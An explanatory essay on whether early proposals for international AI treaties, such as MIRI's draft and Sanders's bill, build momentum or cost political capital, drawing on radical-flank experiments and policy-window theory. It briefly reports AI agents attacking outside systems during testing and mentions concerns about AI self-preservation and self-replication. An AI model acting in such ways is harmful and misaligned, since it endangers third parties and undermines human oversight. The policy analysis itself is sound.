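# Do early pushes for international AI treaties build momentum or spend political capital?

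## What counts as an early treaty push, and what is in dispute

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would bind states to limit or jointly supervise its development. No treaty in force caps how capable an AI system may become. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and a few governments have proposed such limits. The proposals range from a pause (a temporary halt to developing the most capable systems) to a lasting ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most were made when at least one essential government was clearly unwilling to agree. People who want a treaty often share the same fears about AI but disagree about whether these proposals bring one closer.

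An early push is a public proposal for a treaty, pause or ban that an advocate or government makes when the states whose consent it needs would refuse it. Private talks between diplomats do not count, nor do proposals those states already accept.

In the AI case, the refusal comes chiefly from the United States. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that his government "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. President Trump took the same position before Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework,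 according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping argued for cooperation while Trump argued against regulation. So a call for UN oversight is early for Washington but perhaps not for Beijing. Both governments would probably refuse a call to stop building advanced AI.

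### Forms and audiences

Early pushes come in at least five forms, and AI has produced an example of each:

- An open letter: in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).
- A campaign demand: David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on frontier development in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.
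- A draft treaty text: researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants superintelligence work stopped, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).
- A domestic bill that calls for a treaty: Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, according to his Senate office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.
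- A formal state proposal: Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 to explore a framework convention on AI safeguards, as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026).

The employees' letter is a borderline case, since its signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not demand a slowdown. Singapore's proposal shows that an early push need not be radical. Balakrishnan told the Assembly that it was too late to call for a halt, given the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake for the companies. His proposal counts as early because the United States objects to any global scheme.

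Letters and campaign demands are meant for the public and the press, bills for legislators, and draft treaties for the officials who may one day negotiate. But nobody can limit a proposal to its intended audience. Sanders's bill signals seriousness to his supporters, but it also reaches moderate senators, lobbyists and foreign ministries. The detail that makes a text usable also gives opponents something to quote. His office's summary includes a "corporate death penalty" for violators and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and an industry group would probably quote these penalties in an advertisement.

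A bill also takes more work to keep alive than a draft treaty. Both versions of Sanders's bill were still in committee when The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* described them, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he plans to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January. Each time a bill is revived, its sponsor has to find co-sponsors and attention again. A draft treaty can sit unused for years with almost no effort, though it may become outdated as the technology changes.

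### From proposal to ratification

A treaty proposal goes through several steps before it binds any state. States first agree to negotiate, often through a resolution that gives their diplomats a mandate. The diplomats then negotiate a text and adopt it. Governments sign the treaty to signal intent, but signing usually does not yet bind them to its main obligations. They then need to ratify it, which is the domestic approval that binds a state to the treaty. In the United States, this requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force once enough states, or certain named states, have ratified it.

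AI is at the beginning of this sequence. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for AI risks, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. He wants a framework within a year. The hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal, not an agreement, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of pledges from Washington or Beijing. For comparison, the same article notes that shortly before the summit, governments extended their long-running Geneva talks on autonomous weapons to 2028.

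Refusal can therefore mean that a government declines to talk, talks but declines to sign, or signs but fails to win its own legislature's approval. A framework convention of the kind Singapore has in mind makes it easier for governments to agree at first. As Garekar explains it, such a treaty sets out principles and creates institutions, as the UN climate convention did, and provides a structure for later action. An immediate moratorium requires governments to accept nearly all of the commitments at the start.

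### Groundwork or waste

Political capital is the limited stock of access, trust, favours and attention that an advocate or a government can use to get others to act. For example, a legislator who has spent an hour hearing about a moratorium may not have another hour to hear about incident reporting. A policy window is a short period in which decision-makers are willing to act on a problem, for instance after an accident. The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support in public without seeming extreme. Backlash is opposition that exists, or is stronger, because someone made the proposal. Trump's opposition to global AI rules may not be backlash, because he has tied it to the race with China and might object just as firmly if nobody had proposed any.

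Some people think a rejected proposal can still lay groundwork because policy windows are short. If governments are willing to act for only a few months, they will use ideas they already know and texts that already exist, so both must be prepared beforehand. On this view, early rejection is expected and uses little political capital. MIRI concedes that the political will for its proposed agreement does not yet exist, but hopes the agreement can still guide research and policy. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that worried states may prefer steps that only keep a later shutdown possible. It advises against this approach on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand, but MIRI is preparing proposals for it anyway.

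Another argument on this side concerns candour. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025), who is MIRI's president and co-wrote that book, urges people who work on AI policy to name the danger they actually fear. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, and that someone who believes AI may kill everyone and then asks for annual reports looks "fishy". If he is right, holding back a large demand can make a smaller one less persuasive. The essay is more about speech than treaties, but it applies to anyone who plans to keep quiet about a treaty until it is safe to propose one.

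The opposing argument is that a rejected proposal uses up influence and helps opponents. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht, who works on international AI policy, makes this argument to readers who already worry about catastrophic risk. He wrote after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced an earlier bill for a moratorium on building data centres. He expects the pause movement to fail and to leave behind "a much worse environment of AI politics". He argues that moderate lawmakers want an easy way to show that their own AI proposals are not hostile to growth, and that condemning the pause gives them one.

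Leicht objects to the treaty itself because it depends on the hardest part, international participation. If only the United States pauses, chips, money and talent will move elsewhere. A treaty would need almost every relevant state to prevent this, since a single holdout could become the haven for AI development. He doubts that Washington has the soft power over its allies or the leverage over China to bring this about quickly. In his view, a coalition facing an election would then take the domestic half, announce a victory and put off the international half, which would be worse than no pause.

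He wants to protect a series of smaller measures. He would start with transparency, safety reporting, industry coordination and whistleblower protection, then build a supervised market for independent assessment of AI companies, and only afterwards legislate narrowly on whatever problems the assessors find.

An early push can both build momentum and spend political capital. A bill can give a future Congress a first draft and also give a moderate senator a reason to distance herself from the whole subject. The disagreement is about which effect is larger, and that depends on the proposal. Leicht's criticism applies much more strongly to a moratorium than to a call to discuss a framework convention.

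### A simple accounting

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to locate. Let *w* be the chance that a policy window opens. Let *q1* be the chance that states reach agreement in that window if advocates have made the early push, and *q0* the chance if they have not. *V* is the value of the agreement, and *L* is the value of the smaller measures lost because of the push. With the push, the expected value from an agreement is *w* × *q1* × *V*; without it, *w* × *q0* × *V*. The push pays if the difference exceeds the loss:

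*w*(*q1* − *q0*)*V* > *L*

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a window is 0.3 and an agreement is worth 100 units. The push cuts the chance of passing a smaller measure, worth 10 units, by 20 percentage points, so *L* is 0.20 × 10 = 2.

| Effect of the push on agreement | *q1* − *q0* | Expected gain | *L* | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small help | 0.05 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
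| Larger help | 0.10 | 3.0 | 2 | +1.0 |
| Backlash | −0.05 | −1.5 | 2 | −3.5 |

The push breaks even when *q1* − *q0* equals *L* divided by *wV*, here 2/30, or a little under 7 points. Nobody can estimate the effect of a campaign on a future negotiation to within a few points, so two careful people can disagree about whether the push is worthwhile without either having made a mistake. The chance of a window, *w*, matters as much. If *q1* − *q0* is only 5 points, the push becomes worthwhile once *w* rises above 0.4.

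Some advocates think a treaty would prevent human extinction, so they set *V*, the value of the agreement, extremely high. Almost any positive *q1* − *q0* then outweighs the lost reporting law. With *V* at 1,000, even the small increase in the chance of an agreement brings a gain of 15 against a loss of 2. But if a push provokes enough backlash to make *q1* − *q0* negative, a high *V* makes the expected loss larger, because the push lowers the chance of something immensely valuable. For people who agree about the danger, the main question is therefore whether a push raises or lowers the chance of an agreement.

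The formula treats the chance of a window as fixed, although a campaign might itself help to open one. If the chance is *w1* with a campaign and *w0* without, the left side becomes (*w1q1* − *w0q0*)*V*. The loss *L* can also be negative, if an ambitious demand makes modest measures look reasonable and helps them to pass. Soares would presumably put *L* near zero, as he doubts that timid measures achieve much. Leicht would add the risk of a bad half-victory, such as a US-only pause, which the formula omits. If the push raises the chance of that outcome by 2 percentage points and one values it at −50, the expected harm is 1, which cancels the entire net gain in the table's middle row.

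When an early push endangers a smaller measure, that measure is usually the work of someone other than the advocate who launched the push, someone who spent years on it and had no say in the timing.

### The missing comparison

We cannot measure *q1* − *q0* from history because, once an early push has been made, we cannot observe how the same window would have gone without it.

Soares gives an example involving a California bill, SB 1047, rather than a treaty. By his description, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to speak openly of extinction and to demand stronger rules. One of them, a friend, took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become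 law. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken a bill about extinction for ordinary interference with an industry because its demands were so modest. He concedes that the episode "didn't actually discriminate between our views". When Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the government could pause an AI that was getting out of control, he said that he did not know and worried that China would not pause. Soares's friends took this as a bad sign, but Soares thought Vance was taking the problem seriously.

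Timing makes the inference harder still, because the events that prompt people to propose treaties also move governments. In September 2026 more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding government oversight of frontier models, according to Garekar. It followed three years of early pushes and a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during testing, an episode the company called a "warning shot", as The Indian Express noted. These facts are consistent with crediting either the campaigners or the incident.

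The harm from an early push also tends to show up before the benefit. A hostile speech or a failed bill is visible within weeks, while any gain comes only once a window opens. With the illustrative *w* of 0.3, no window opens in seven cases out of ten, and in those cases even a well-judged push looks like a failure.

Counting cases would not help much. Suppose that *q0* is 0.2 and *q1* is 0.3. Agreement then follows 9 per cent of the time with a push and 6 per cent without one. A researcher would need about 1,200 comparable cases of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Arms control and environmental diplomacy have produced far fewer cases, and those are not comparable. Historians also remember the proposals that became treaties far better than those that did not.

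Researchers can get around the problem when they study individual steps in the process. They can show an extreme proposal to a random half of a sample and compare how the two halves rate a moderate one. No one can run that experiment on a government deciding whether to negotiate, so the best substitute is officials' testimony about why they acted. Testimony also has limits. Soares's friend was impressed by the endorsements the blunt book attracted but still doubted that SB 1047 should have been blunter, because courage that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

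## How a proposal that cannot pass may make an idea acceptable

Defenders of early pushes often claim that a demand can fail and still change what other people will accept. In their account, proposing an extreme option, such as a treaty that halts the development of advanced AI, widens the range of options people have in mind. A middle option, such as mandatory safety reporting or a framework convention, then starts to look moderate beside the halt. Politicians adopt it because supporting it no longer makes them look extreme.

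The process can fail at any step. Most people may never hear of the treaty. Those who do may decide that the reporting law is part of the same scheme and reject both. Or voters may come to support the reporting law while legislators see no reason to pass it. Experimenters have mostly studied the middle of this process, by asking people to judge a milder option just after seeing an extreme one.

### What the Overton window was meant to describe

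The Overton window is named after Joseph Overton, who worked at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, in the 1990s. He ordered the possible policies on an issue from the least government control to the most, and observed that at any time politicians could support only those within a certain range, or window, and still expect to win elections. The idea helped to explain the purpose of think tanks. On this view, politicians mostly follow the window, so an organisation that wants a policy outside it has to change the public's mind first.

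Activists later turned this description into a tactic. They held that arguing loudly for an extreme position moves the whole window towards it, even if nobody comes to accept that position. Overton's own account relied on persuading some people to agree with a policy, whereas the tactic relies on people rejecting the extreme policy but finding a milder one better by comparison.

A treaty advocate may be counting on persuasion or on contrast. Soares is trying to persuade people that AI could kill everyone and that they should support a halt for that reason. Someone who calls for a halt in the hope of getting a reporting law is counting on the law to look moderate by contrast. If persuasion works, support for the halt itself should grow over time, and repeated polls test that better than experiments do. The experiments below mostly test contrast.

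### Contrast between policies

A simple model shows how contrast could work. Suppose people place AI policies on a scale of strictness that starts at 0, for no rules. Mandatory reporting is at 3, and a licence for each large model is at 5. If licensing is the strictest option anybody mentions, reporting is three-fifths of the way to the extreme. If a campaign then proposes a global halt, which is at 10, reporting is only three-tenths of the way and licensing is at the midpoint. Someone who dislikes extremes, and who judges a policy by its place in the range, will find both milder than before.

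In six survey experiments on American politics, respondents judged mainstream policies on either side of an issue, and some also saw an extreme alternative. Seeing the extreme alternative made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. Respondents' own positions on the issues did not measurably change. The size of the effect differed between samples, and some samples were made up of online workers, among whom liberals were overrepresented.

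These experiments are probably the most relevant to a draft treaty, because they compare policies without involving protest. But they depend on a familiar left-right scale, on which an extreme option helps the mainstream policy on its own side. It is unclear which side a halt to AI is on, since it has attracted both left-wing and right-wing populists in the United States. Voters who see it as a left-wing idea would contrast it with different moderate policies than voters who see it as an anti-business idea from the right.

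In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues described a related technique for requests between individuals, which they called door-in-the-face. They asked students to volunteer every week for two years, which almost everyone would refuse, and then asked them to volunteer for a single outing. Students who had refused the large favour agreed to the small one more often than students who were asked only for the small one. The researchers thought this happened because when the person asking makes a concession, the other person feels some pressure to make one too.

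That explanation matters for treaties because it requires the same person to make both requests. If someone else makes the second one, nobody has conceded anything. In AI policy, the people who call for a halt and the people who draft reporting laws are usually different, and some of the drafters, like Leicht, oppose the halt. The technique fits a negotiation between governments better. A state that opens with a moratorium and then settles for a framework convention has visibly made a concession, and its counterparts may feel that they owe one in return. Even then, the technique may work less well on diplomats, who have instructions from home and months to think, than on students approached on a campus path.

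### When the extreme option comes from a radical group

Most of the recent experiments concern protest movements. Researchers on social movements call a movement's more extreme members its radical flank. The radical flank effect is positive if these members raise support for the movement's moderates and negative if they lower it. Historical evidence on this effect is hard to interpret. The sociologist Herbert Haines argued in 1984 that radical civil rights organisations had brought more white donations to the moderate ones, according to Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest. But radicals sometimes turn to extreme tactics because the moderates are already winning support, which would produce the same pattern in the historical record.

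Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning whether people read about radicals. In two online experiments with 2,772 Americans in total, participants read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had either a radical or a moderate agenda, and either radical or moderate tactics, which made four versions. The second group was always moderate and had the same description in every version, so any difference in how people rated it across versions was due to the first group.

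One experiment was about animal rights. The radical agenda was to end all human consumption of animals, and the radical tactics included dousing streets and delivery trucks with blood and, in some cases, advocating violence. The other experiment was about climate. The radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, while the moderate agenda was to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years. The radical activists damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

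Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) used invented newspaper articles in *The Radical Flank*. The articles in their British study described two groups protesting against a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. Some participants read that both groups were peaceful. Others read that the smaller group harassed people and that its demonstration injured a security guard. Their American study did the same with two groups that opposed fracking. Kane (2025) repeated the catering study with a small American sample and self-published the result as *Replication of The Radical Flank*. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a much larger experiment on a representative French sample. Some participants read about one of four protests, which ranged from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, and a control group read about none.

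The table shows how much support for the moderate group changed when the other group used radical tactics. Changes are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The figures in the first two rows are calculated from the published averages.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in support for the moderate group |
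|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, US | 1,116 | +0.14 |
| Climate, US | 1,656 | +0.14 |
| University catering, UK | 485 | +0.50 |
| Fracking, US | 455 | +0.16, not significant |
| University catering, US repeat | 127 | +0.03, not significant |
| Climate, France | 8,001 | no evidence of an increase |

The 0.50 looks like an outlier. Kane's sample was too small to detect an effect of 0.14, but his result is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.50, because its plausible range is about −0.3 to +0.4. His participants were also less conservative than the British ones, and a smaller share were women, which may explain part of the gap.

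The French result is harder to reconcile with the effect. If the sample divided evenly between the control group and the four protests, each group had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect the size of the American one more than nine times in ten. French audiences may react differently, or some difference between the designs may matter. The American experiment compared a radical first group with a moderate first group, while the French one compared people who had read about a protest with people who had read about none. Together, the experiments suggest that the effect on moderates is small and does not always occur.

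There is also evidence from a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) compares surveys of the same people just before and just after the protests. Social Change Lab, which ran the survey, reports 1,741 respondents in the first round and 1,415 in the second. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

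The survey had no control group because the protests were national news, and a UN climate summit took place in the same fortnight. The researchers argue that the summit cannot easily explain why awareness of Just Stop Oil in particular was associated with support for Friends of the Earth. That is reasonable, but people who follow climate news closely would probably notice both groups. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have made the contrast between them sharper than it is in ordinary life.

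The moderates' gains did not extend to support for their policies. Support for climate policies rose over the fortnight, but it did not rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The association was slightly negative but not statistically significant. Simpson and colleagues likewise found no change in support for climate policies when the flank was radical. In France, support fell, and it fell further as the protests became more extreme.

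Other researchers disagree about how far the damage spreads. Willer and Feinberg, two of the three researchers behind the American flank experiments, had earlier run six experiments with Chloe Kovacheff on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Extreme protest made people identify less with the protesters' side, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and his colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Disruptive protesters harmed their own standing in these studies, but there was no evidence that they harmed the wider cause. The French experiment should count for more here because it has far more participants than either of Nylund's. Advocates of a treaty need support for a policy,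 and none of these protest studies shows that a radical flank makes a movement's policies more popular.

### Radical demands and ordinary tactics

A treaty proposal is usually a radical demand that its advocates pursue by ordinary means, such as publishing a draft, briefing officials and holding legal demonstrations. This matters because Simpson and colleagues varied demands and tactics separately and concluded that only radical tactics increased support for a movement's moderate faction. They guess that outsiders trust activists' actions more than their stated demands, since a group can choose its words to present itself well.

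The two versions in which the first group was peaceful are the closest comparison to a draft treaty. Support for the moderate group averaged 5.12 on a seven-point scale when the first group made a radical demand and 4.90 when it made a moderate one, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. In the climate experiment, the averages were 70.2 and 68.4 out of 100, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. With roughly 280 and 410 people per version, respectively, chance could easily produce differences of this size, so the radical demand may have had a small benefit or none.

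The experiments also gave demands a weaker test than tactics. In the climate study, the radical tactics raised ratings of how radical the group's tactics were by 46 points out of 100, while the radical agenda raised ratings of how radical its agenda was by only 26. If contrast grows with the distance between the groups, a less radical demand should have a smaller effect, and these samples were too small to rule one out. People may find a demand to stop building the world's most valuable technology, because it might kill everyone, more radical than a one-year deadline on fossil fuels, or they may not take it literally enough to be shocked.

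The radical demand did not lower support for the moderate group in either experiment, so these results don't support the fear that a call for a halt will automatically reduce support for a reporting law. But the group that made the demand lost a lot of support. In the animal rights experiment, support for it was 4.46 with the moderate agenda and 2.53 with the radical one, a fall about twice as large as the one that radical tactics caused.

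Politicians face a similar penalty. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens' Preferences* reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,006 people in the United States and 1,999 in Israel, in which participants chose between candidates with randomly varied characteristics. Candidates who were extreme in their positions or their style lost 16 percentage points of support on average. Voters penalised extreme candidates from their own party too. So a campaign group can call for a halt more easily than a senator, who would lose votes while any benefit went to more moderate colleagues.

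The timing also differs, because participants in the American experiments read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this favours contrast and that, with a longer gap, people might instead blend the two groups. Governments may not consider a milder treaty until years after the first draft. These experiments cannot show whether anyone would still remember the draft by then, or whether they would remember it as a contrast to the milder treaty or as the same idea.

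Opponents will also respond in the meantime, and they may claim that the moderate group is a front for the radicals. Participants in the experiments heard no such claim. Simpson and colleagues expect that a campaign like this, if people believed it, would weaken the positive effect and might reverse it. A government that wanted to defeat a reporting law would have an obvious reason to describe it as the first stage of the halt. Moderates can counter this by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals, but that helps only if journalists report it.

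The audience in these studies also differs from the one that decides on treaties. In the fracking study, the moderate group gained support only among people who already sympathised with environmental causes, and the test of whether they differed from everyone else was inconclusive. If the pattern is real, it would help little with ratification, which needs senators from both parties. Simpson and colleagues, however, found the same effect among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Both studies asked members of the public to rate groups they had just heard of. A foreign ministry comparing a moratorium with a framework convention has lawyers, interests and institutional memory, and the contrast may not sway it at all.

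None of the experiments described here used a message about AI. A useful experiment that did would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would show a random half of a sample a proposal for a treaty to halt advanced AI, then ask everyone about a reporting law and a framework convention, some straight away and others several weeks later. A further group would hear an opponent say that the reporting law was a step towards the halt. The researchers would need about 800 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, and more than 4,300 per group if the true effect were 0.06. Finding no effect in a sample of a few hundred would therefore be very weak evidence that there was none.

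### Are there moderates who could benefit?

Leicht doubts that the effect can apply to the AI pause. A radical flank helps moderates who share its broad goals but prefer softer means, and he thinks the pause has no such moderates. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre moratorium, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the whole idea within hours, in terms such as "idiocy" and "China First", rather than proposing a gentler version. Another Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, put forward an AI proposal at around that time, but Leicht found it barely recognisable as dealing with the same subject.

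He blames the makeup of the coalition. The moratorium's sympathisers come from the far ends of both parties, such as Sanders on the left and the Republican senator Josh Hawley on the right. Climate activists have many people between them and the centre who want the same thing more slowly, but the moratorium's coalition lacks such people. Moderates in Congress also tend to regard an idea with supporters like these as unserious, so the radicals' bipartisanship helps less than it seems to.

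Leicht also argues that a watered-down pause could be worse than nothing, whereas climate activists can welcome almost any measure moderates pass to cut emissions, because each one does some good. He expects moderates to borrow the popular parts of the case for a pause, such as the fear of losing jobs, and drop the concern about catastrophe that led pause advocates to start campaigning. He accepts that good policy needs some overreaching proposals next to it, but he thinks the pause is unsound and too prominent to serve that purpose.

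The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, a bill from Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, is a good test of both arguments. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office, says the bill would authorise research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The programme would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and to prevent these traits. Sherman wants to spend "a few million" on this, compared with the trillions that go into making AI more powerful. His office says that the six-month pause Elon Musk and others asked for in 2023 did not happen, and that no future pause is likely. It also says the bill was developed with Soares, and cites the title of his book as a summary of the risk.

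Sherman fits Leicht's description of the missing moderate fairly well. He shares the pause advocates' fear that AI will acquire goals of its own and turn on people, but he proposes a much softer remedy. He also contradicts the prediction that moderates will keep the argument about jobs and drop the one about catastrophe. His office dismisses risks to privacy as "relatively moderate harms" and complains that almost nobody is working on the catastrophic ones. His research programme would not slow any AI company down, so someone who thinks a halt is urgent may feel that the proposal has lost its most important part.

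It is less clear that the calls for a pause caused any of this, since Sherman may have worried about AI before he met Soares. Contrast doesn't seem to explain it either. A moderate benefits from contrast by standing apart from the radical, but Sherman's office advertises the connection and asks readers to take Soares's book seriously. This looks more like Overton's original account, in which someone argues for an unpopular idea and persuades a listener of part of it. Soares would probably see it as support for speaking plainly. One sympathetic legislator is also far from a majority, and a legislator can sponsor a bill without persuading any colleague to vote for it.

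Leicht's argument is also mainly about Congress. Internationally, there are more candidates for the middle position. Singapore's proposal at the UN is close to what the contrast theory predicts. Singapore's foreign minister mentioned a halt, rejected it, and presented a framework convention as the reasonable alternative. We do not know whether the calls for a halt made that speech easier to give.

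In Washington, the co-sponsors of Sherman's bill would be more informative than the bill itself. If senators or representatives who condemned the data-centre moratorium co-sponsored the bill, they would be treating it as the sensible alternative, and Leicht's objection would be much weaker. If they avoided the bill because Soares had helped to write it, Leicht would have been right to worry about the association.

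## How text drafted early is used when governments are ready to act

A rejected proposal can help even if it never changes what the public finds acceptable. Officials who suddenly want an agreement need a text to work from, and they may take up one written years earlier. Whether they do depends on how good the text is and whether the right people know it exists.

### Problems, proposals and politics

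The best-known account of this process is political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health or transport. Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice problems after an accident or a rise in costs. Specialists work on proposals in their own circles, often for years and without a particular crisis in mind. Politics changes with elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shifts, and somebody then has to bring the three together before it closes. If no workable proposal is available, officials turn to other issues.

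In one of his cases, the Nixon administration wanted a response to rising medical costs in 1970. Paul Ellwood, a doctor who ran a research group in Minnesota, persuaded officials to support prepaid medical plans, in which patients pay a fixed fee in advance. Such plans had existed for decades, but Ellwood gave them a new name, health maintenance organisations. In 1973 Congress passed a law to promote them.

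Kingdon called the work that people do before a window opens "softening up". They give speeches, circulate papers and introduce bills that they know will fail. Other specialists get used to the ideas, criticise them and improve them. The ideas that survive are the ones that specialists consider feasible and compatible with their values, and that they expect to be affordable and acceptable to the public. Kingdon's account is probably the best theoretical support for early pushes, because it implies that even a bill with no chance of passing can be useful.

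Kingdon studied a single government, however, and a treaty needs several governments to be ready to act at the same time. If Washington and Beijing each had an independent 30 per cent chance of being willing to act in a given period, the chance that both would be willing is 9 per cent. An incident that frightened both governments would raise that chance considerably.

### The MIRI draft

Specialists have been drafting AI treaties for several years. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) noted that few people had tried to write a concrete text, and proposed one that borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in 2025, is much more detailed.

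MIRI's proposed agreement would limit the computing power used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that companies could not repeat some training runs they have already done. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could still use existing models.

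Other provisions in the MIRI draft are meant to enforce this limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods, since these let developers get more from the same computing power. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. A council initially made up of the United States and China would run the agreement. As a last resort, a state could sabotage or bomb facilities in a country that was trying to build superintelligence.

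No government is close to accepting this, so MIRI also describes a path towards it in six stages. It calls the path hypothetical and does not recommend it as such:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
2. They open secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.
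3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on its social effects.
6. They put the solutions into practice and allow superintelligence to be built.

The first two stages need little political will because companies could carry on with almost everything they do now, while the third prepares governments to stop them. Staging therefore makes it easier to begin, but the later steps need as much political will as they would without staging. Governments might also stop at the second stage and present it as the solution.

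Something like the second stage may already have begun. At their summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, considers this the summit's one noteworthy result. MIRI had listed AI hotlines between the two governments among the steps that could start immediately. There is no sign that its list influenced the summit, and rival powers have used hotlines since the Cold War.

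MIRI argues that governments shouldn't wait to pause until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, and a pause after that point would be much harder to enforce. Once a dangerous system exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. While governments wait, chips spread to more places, and states may build secret facilities.

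This is an argument for limiting AI early, and it creates a problem for anyone keeping a draft ready for a crisis. The crisis that makes governments willing to act might be the arrival of the kind of system the draft was meant to prevent. MIRI's text would then be partly out of date because it focuses on training, and MIRI acknowledges that controls on the use of AI would have to be more invasive.

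### What drafting settles in advance

People who draft a treaty have to define their terms. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, points out that employees of AI companies called in an open letter for international efforts to pace AI development but didn't define the mechanisms. An official who agreed with the letter would still have to decide what to count, where to set the limit and who should check compliance. A draft gives that official an answer to each question, though the answer may be wrong.

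Drafting early also brings out objections while there is time to answer them. MIRI's researchers, for example, respond to the claims that their plan would help authoritarian governments and that AI itself could soon do the safety research. They also cite a precedent for each article of their draft. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer questions about a suspected violation, and MIRI cuts this to five because digital developments move faster. Such precedents would probably help an official reassure a cautious legal department, but MIRI notes that they show only that states can adopt a mechanism, not that it will work for AI.

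Training people is some of the most useful preparation. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, argue that AI governance cannot work without trained regulators, auditors and incident responders, and that many countries in Asia and the Pacific lack them. MIRI wants governments to pay for pilot projects that look for data centres in satellite images. Such skills may last longer than any text, because someone who can estimate a country's chip stock can help negotiate a treaty that no one has thought of yet.

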